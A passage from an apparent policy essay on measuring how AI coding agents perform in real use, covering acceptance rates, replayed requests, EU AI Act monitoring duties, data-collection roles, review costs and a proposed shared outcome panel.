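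Acceptance rates come closest to the coding example above. In a 2022 study of its coding assistant Copilot, GitHub also checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code up to ten minutes later. Checking after 30 days would be much more informative. Acceptance rates describe short suggestions better than the work of an agent that changes many files by itself.

Replaying recorded requests is the best existing way to control for changes in users' tasks. A developer removes identifying details from the requests and runs them through a new model. The old and new models then get the same tasks, and the requests look less like a test. But no user sees the new model's answers, so someone still has to judge them. Replaying an agent's work also requires a copy of the files and tools it had at the time.

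Incident collections, such as the AI Incident Database, rely heavily on news coverage and submissions, but they are useful for deciding what an audit should look for.

The published studies don't give outsiders a random sample of tasks with verified outcomes. Anthropic and OpenAI could probably add some outcome labels quickly, especially in coding, where their agents often work directly in the customer's project. Independent access would take longer because both the developer and the customer would have to consent.

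### Legal duties to monitor

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. The systems must also keep automatic logs, and the organisations using them must watch for problems and inform the provider. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and some medical devices, but an ordinary coding agent would usually not count as high-risk.

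The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

General-purpose models, including those behind chatbots and coding agents, have separate rules. These took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of the most capable models must assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its signatories commit to monitoring the most capable models after release and giving independent evaluators suitable access.

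These duties could support an indicator but don't create one. The code of practice concentrates on severe risks, such as help with weapons or loss of control over a model, so a developer can comply without measuring how often users keep the code its agent writes. The Act also sets no common unit for comparing benchmark scores with field performance, and doesn't require developers to publish success rates for each model. For cars, the law specified the meter, the data, the reporting dates and the comparison with the official value.

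### Who should collect the data

The minimum record needs no conversations or code, which removes much of the privacy problem. The customer can keep that material and replace its own name with a random task number. Similarly, the car rules let authorities use vehicle identification numbers only to process the data and keep them no longer than necessary. Rare tasks could still identify a company, so published groups would need a minimum size.

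Reviewers need to see the work, so confidential projects would have to use reviewers inside the company. An outside auditor could recheck a small sample under a confidentiality agreement. Developers also have secrets, including how their harnesses work and how many tasks they handle. A version code can identify a harness without describing it, and an auditor could verify the total number of tasks but publish only the share covered.

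Storing the data would be cheap. The Commission's staff document estimates that a shared platform for data from 22 million vehicles would cost €1.2 million to build and €200,000 a year to run, or about one cent per vehicle. Separate systems in all 27 member states would cost €16.2 million to build and €2.7 million a year to run. These are rough estimates for an illustrative case, but they suggest that AI developers and customers should also share one format and one platform.

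Human judgement would cost far more. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes per task and costs $100 an hour, reviewing 7,100 tasks for one comparison between two models would come to about $178,000. Automatic checks for reversals would reduce the cost, since people would then review only unclear cases and a random sample of the rest.

| Collector | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Knows the exact version, the harness and the total number of tasks | Rarely sees later outcomes, and benefits from a good result |
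| Customer | Knows whether the work lasted and how much time it took | Has few tasks, and may not know when the model changed |
| Trusted third party | Can pool data and compare developers by one standard | Depends on the other two for access |

A combination would work best. The provider would certify the version and harness, the customer would record the outcome, and the third party would draw the sample and publish the results for each developer. The third party should choose the tasks before anyone knows the outcomes, so that neither the provider nor the customer can leave out failures. If 200 companies each contributed 36 coding tasks, split at random between an old and a new model, each model would get 3,600 tasks, enough to detect a change in success rate from 70% to 73%.

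Such a panel could start without a new law, since companies already control their own project records. Customers could even include models from a developer that declined to take part, as long as they knew which version they were using. Only the provider can reliably supply that information, so the most useful first legal requirement would be for providers to disclose the model version and any silent updates.
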